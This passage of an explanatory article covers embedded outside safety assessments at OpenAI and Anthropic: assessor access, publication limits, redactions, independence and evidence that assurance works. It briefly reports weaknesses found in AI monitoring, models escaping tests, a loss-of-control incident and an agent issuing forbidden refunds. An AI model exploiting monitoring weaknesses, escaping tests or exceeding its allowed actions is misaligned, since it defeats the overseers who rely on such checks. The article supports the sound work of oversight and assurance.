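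In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Transluce will examine the alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training.

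If Apollo's six work full time, they will put in 24 person-months, compared with about four for the external review of DeepMind's safety case and less than one for METR's first visit to Anthropic. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the radio station that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

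Conversations with staff matter because no team can read everything. Suppose 10 of a million internal records show a problem and the assessors read 1% of the records at random. Their chance of seeing even one of the 10 is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%$$

An employee who says "look at the runs from the second week of May" could raise that chance enormously. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

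Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of them in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, but either account could lead a cautious employee to say less.

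Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Amodei had given this kind of check as a main reason for having embedded evaluators. It would be more like a compliance audit, the kind of audit outside auditors are usually most willing to sign.

### What the public gets to read

Reuters reported that by early October, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. Evaluators pushed back, and METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Within days, Anthropic gave METR terms that met at least part of that request. The timing suggests that METR's bargaining helped, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had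 become more open during them.

OpenAI's terms also changed. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce are now allowed to tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when somebody could exploit a flaw, but less so when the finding is that a company broke its own policy. A long delay also leaves outsiders with older findings.

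METR's work at Anthropic shows the extent of the new rights. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help competitors. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

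A reader therefore knows that METR saw more than the public did, and roughly what is missing, but has to trust METR's judgement. That might have satisfied most people in the British focus groups, but probably not another expert who would interpret the same evidence differently.

The companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives some reason to trust METR, because it shows that METR did not simply endorse its host's conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement also supports Pattern Labs' advice to settle on a clear threshold before the test.

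### Who chooses and pays the assessors

Independence remains the least settled part of the new arrangements. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing. Anthropic will fund the consultancy Accenture's work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

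Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy. People have long had the same concern about auditors paid by their clients, and the $1 billion doesn't resolve it.

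The White House accord of September 2026 leaves these choices to the companies. It encourages each of them to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", in wording quoted by CNBC. An auditor might check only whether a company follows its own rules, and an evaluator might only test a model, so two signatories could both keep the pledge but receive very different scrutiny. The accord did have some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. But the accord is voluntary, and a company could presumably leave it with few consequences.

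Buyers had also complained that they couldn't tell a legitimate auditor from a bad one. A public registry such as California's can show who has registered, but registration alone doesn't prove competence. Brundage and colleagues want a stronger body, modelled on the American regulator of accountancy firms, that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

### Does any of this reduce harm?

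METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March, and METR and Redwood found more at OpenAI in the summer. OpenAI told the assessors it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If the fixes work, and if an agent would otherwise have exploited one of the weaknesses, the assessment prevented some harm, but nobody can say how much. Any estimate would also have to subtract the harm that tests cause when a model escapes them.

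The Ada Lovelace Institute reported in May 2026 that there is limited evidence that assurance works, which is different from evidence that it fails. The report came before most of the embedded assessments, but those have not yet added much evidence. Their reports describe access, methods and findings, but readers would also need to know what the developer then did differently. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish which recommendations they accept and report on their progress, which would at least show whether assessments change decisions.

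Incident counts won't easily settle the matter. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, but a figure like that depends partly on how hard people look for incidents. Suppose the retailer checks a random 10% of its refunds one year and finds 10 forbidden ones, then checks a random 30% the next year and finds 18. The recorded number has nearly doubled, but the estimated total has fallen from 100 to 60. Good assurance can make a company's record look worse while its systems improve, so a fair comparison has to adjust for how much each company checked.

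Some critics think assurance could do harm by making people feel safer than they are. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the American digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects them to find real problems in the areas they reach and leave the rest unexamined.

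John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the same arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Assessors also respond to the charge of false comfort by publishing the limits of their work along with the results. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions it works under, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. Transluce also says embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight.

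This reply works for people who read the reports. It works less well for a customer or legislator who hears only that outsiders have checked the model, and neither Apollo nor Transluce can control how a company's marketing describes their work. But part of the benefit doesn't depend on what the public believes, because a weakness that METR finds and Anthropic repairs is gone even if nobody outside reads about it. False comfort does more damage when a government drops a law, or a buyer skips its own tests, because an assessment exists. The retailer would make that mistake if it stopped testing its refund agent because of METR's findings about AI research at Anthropic.
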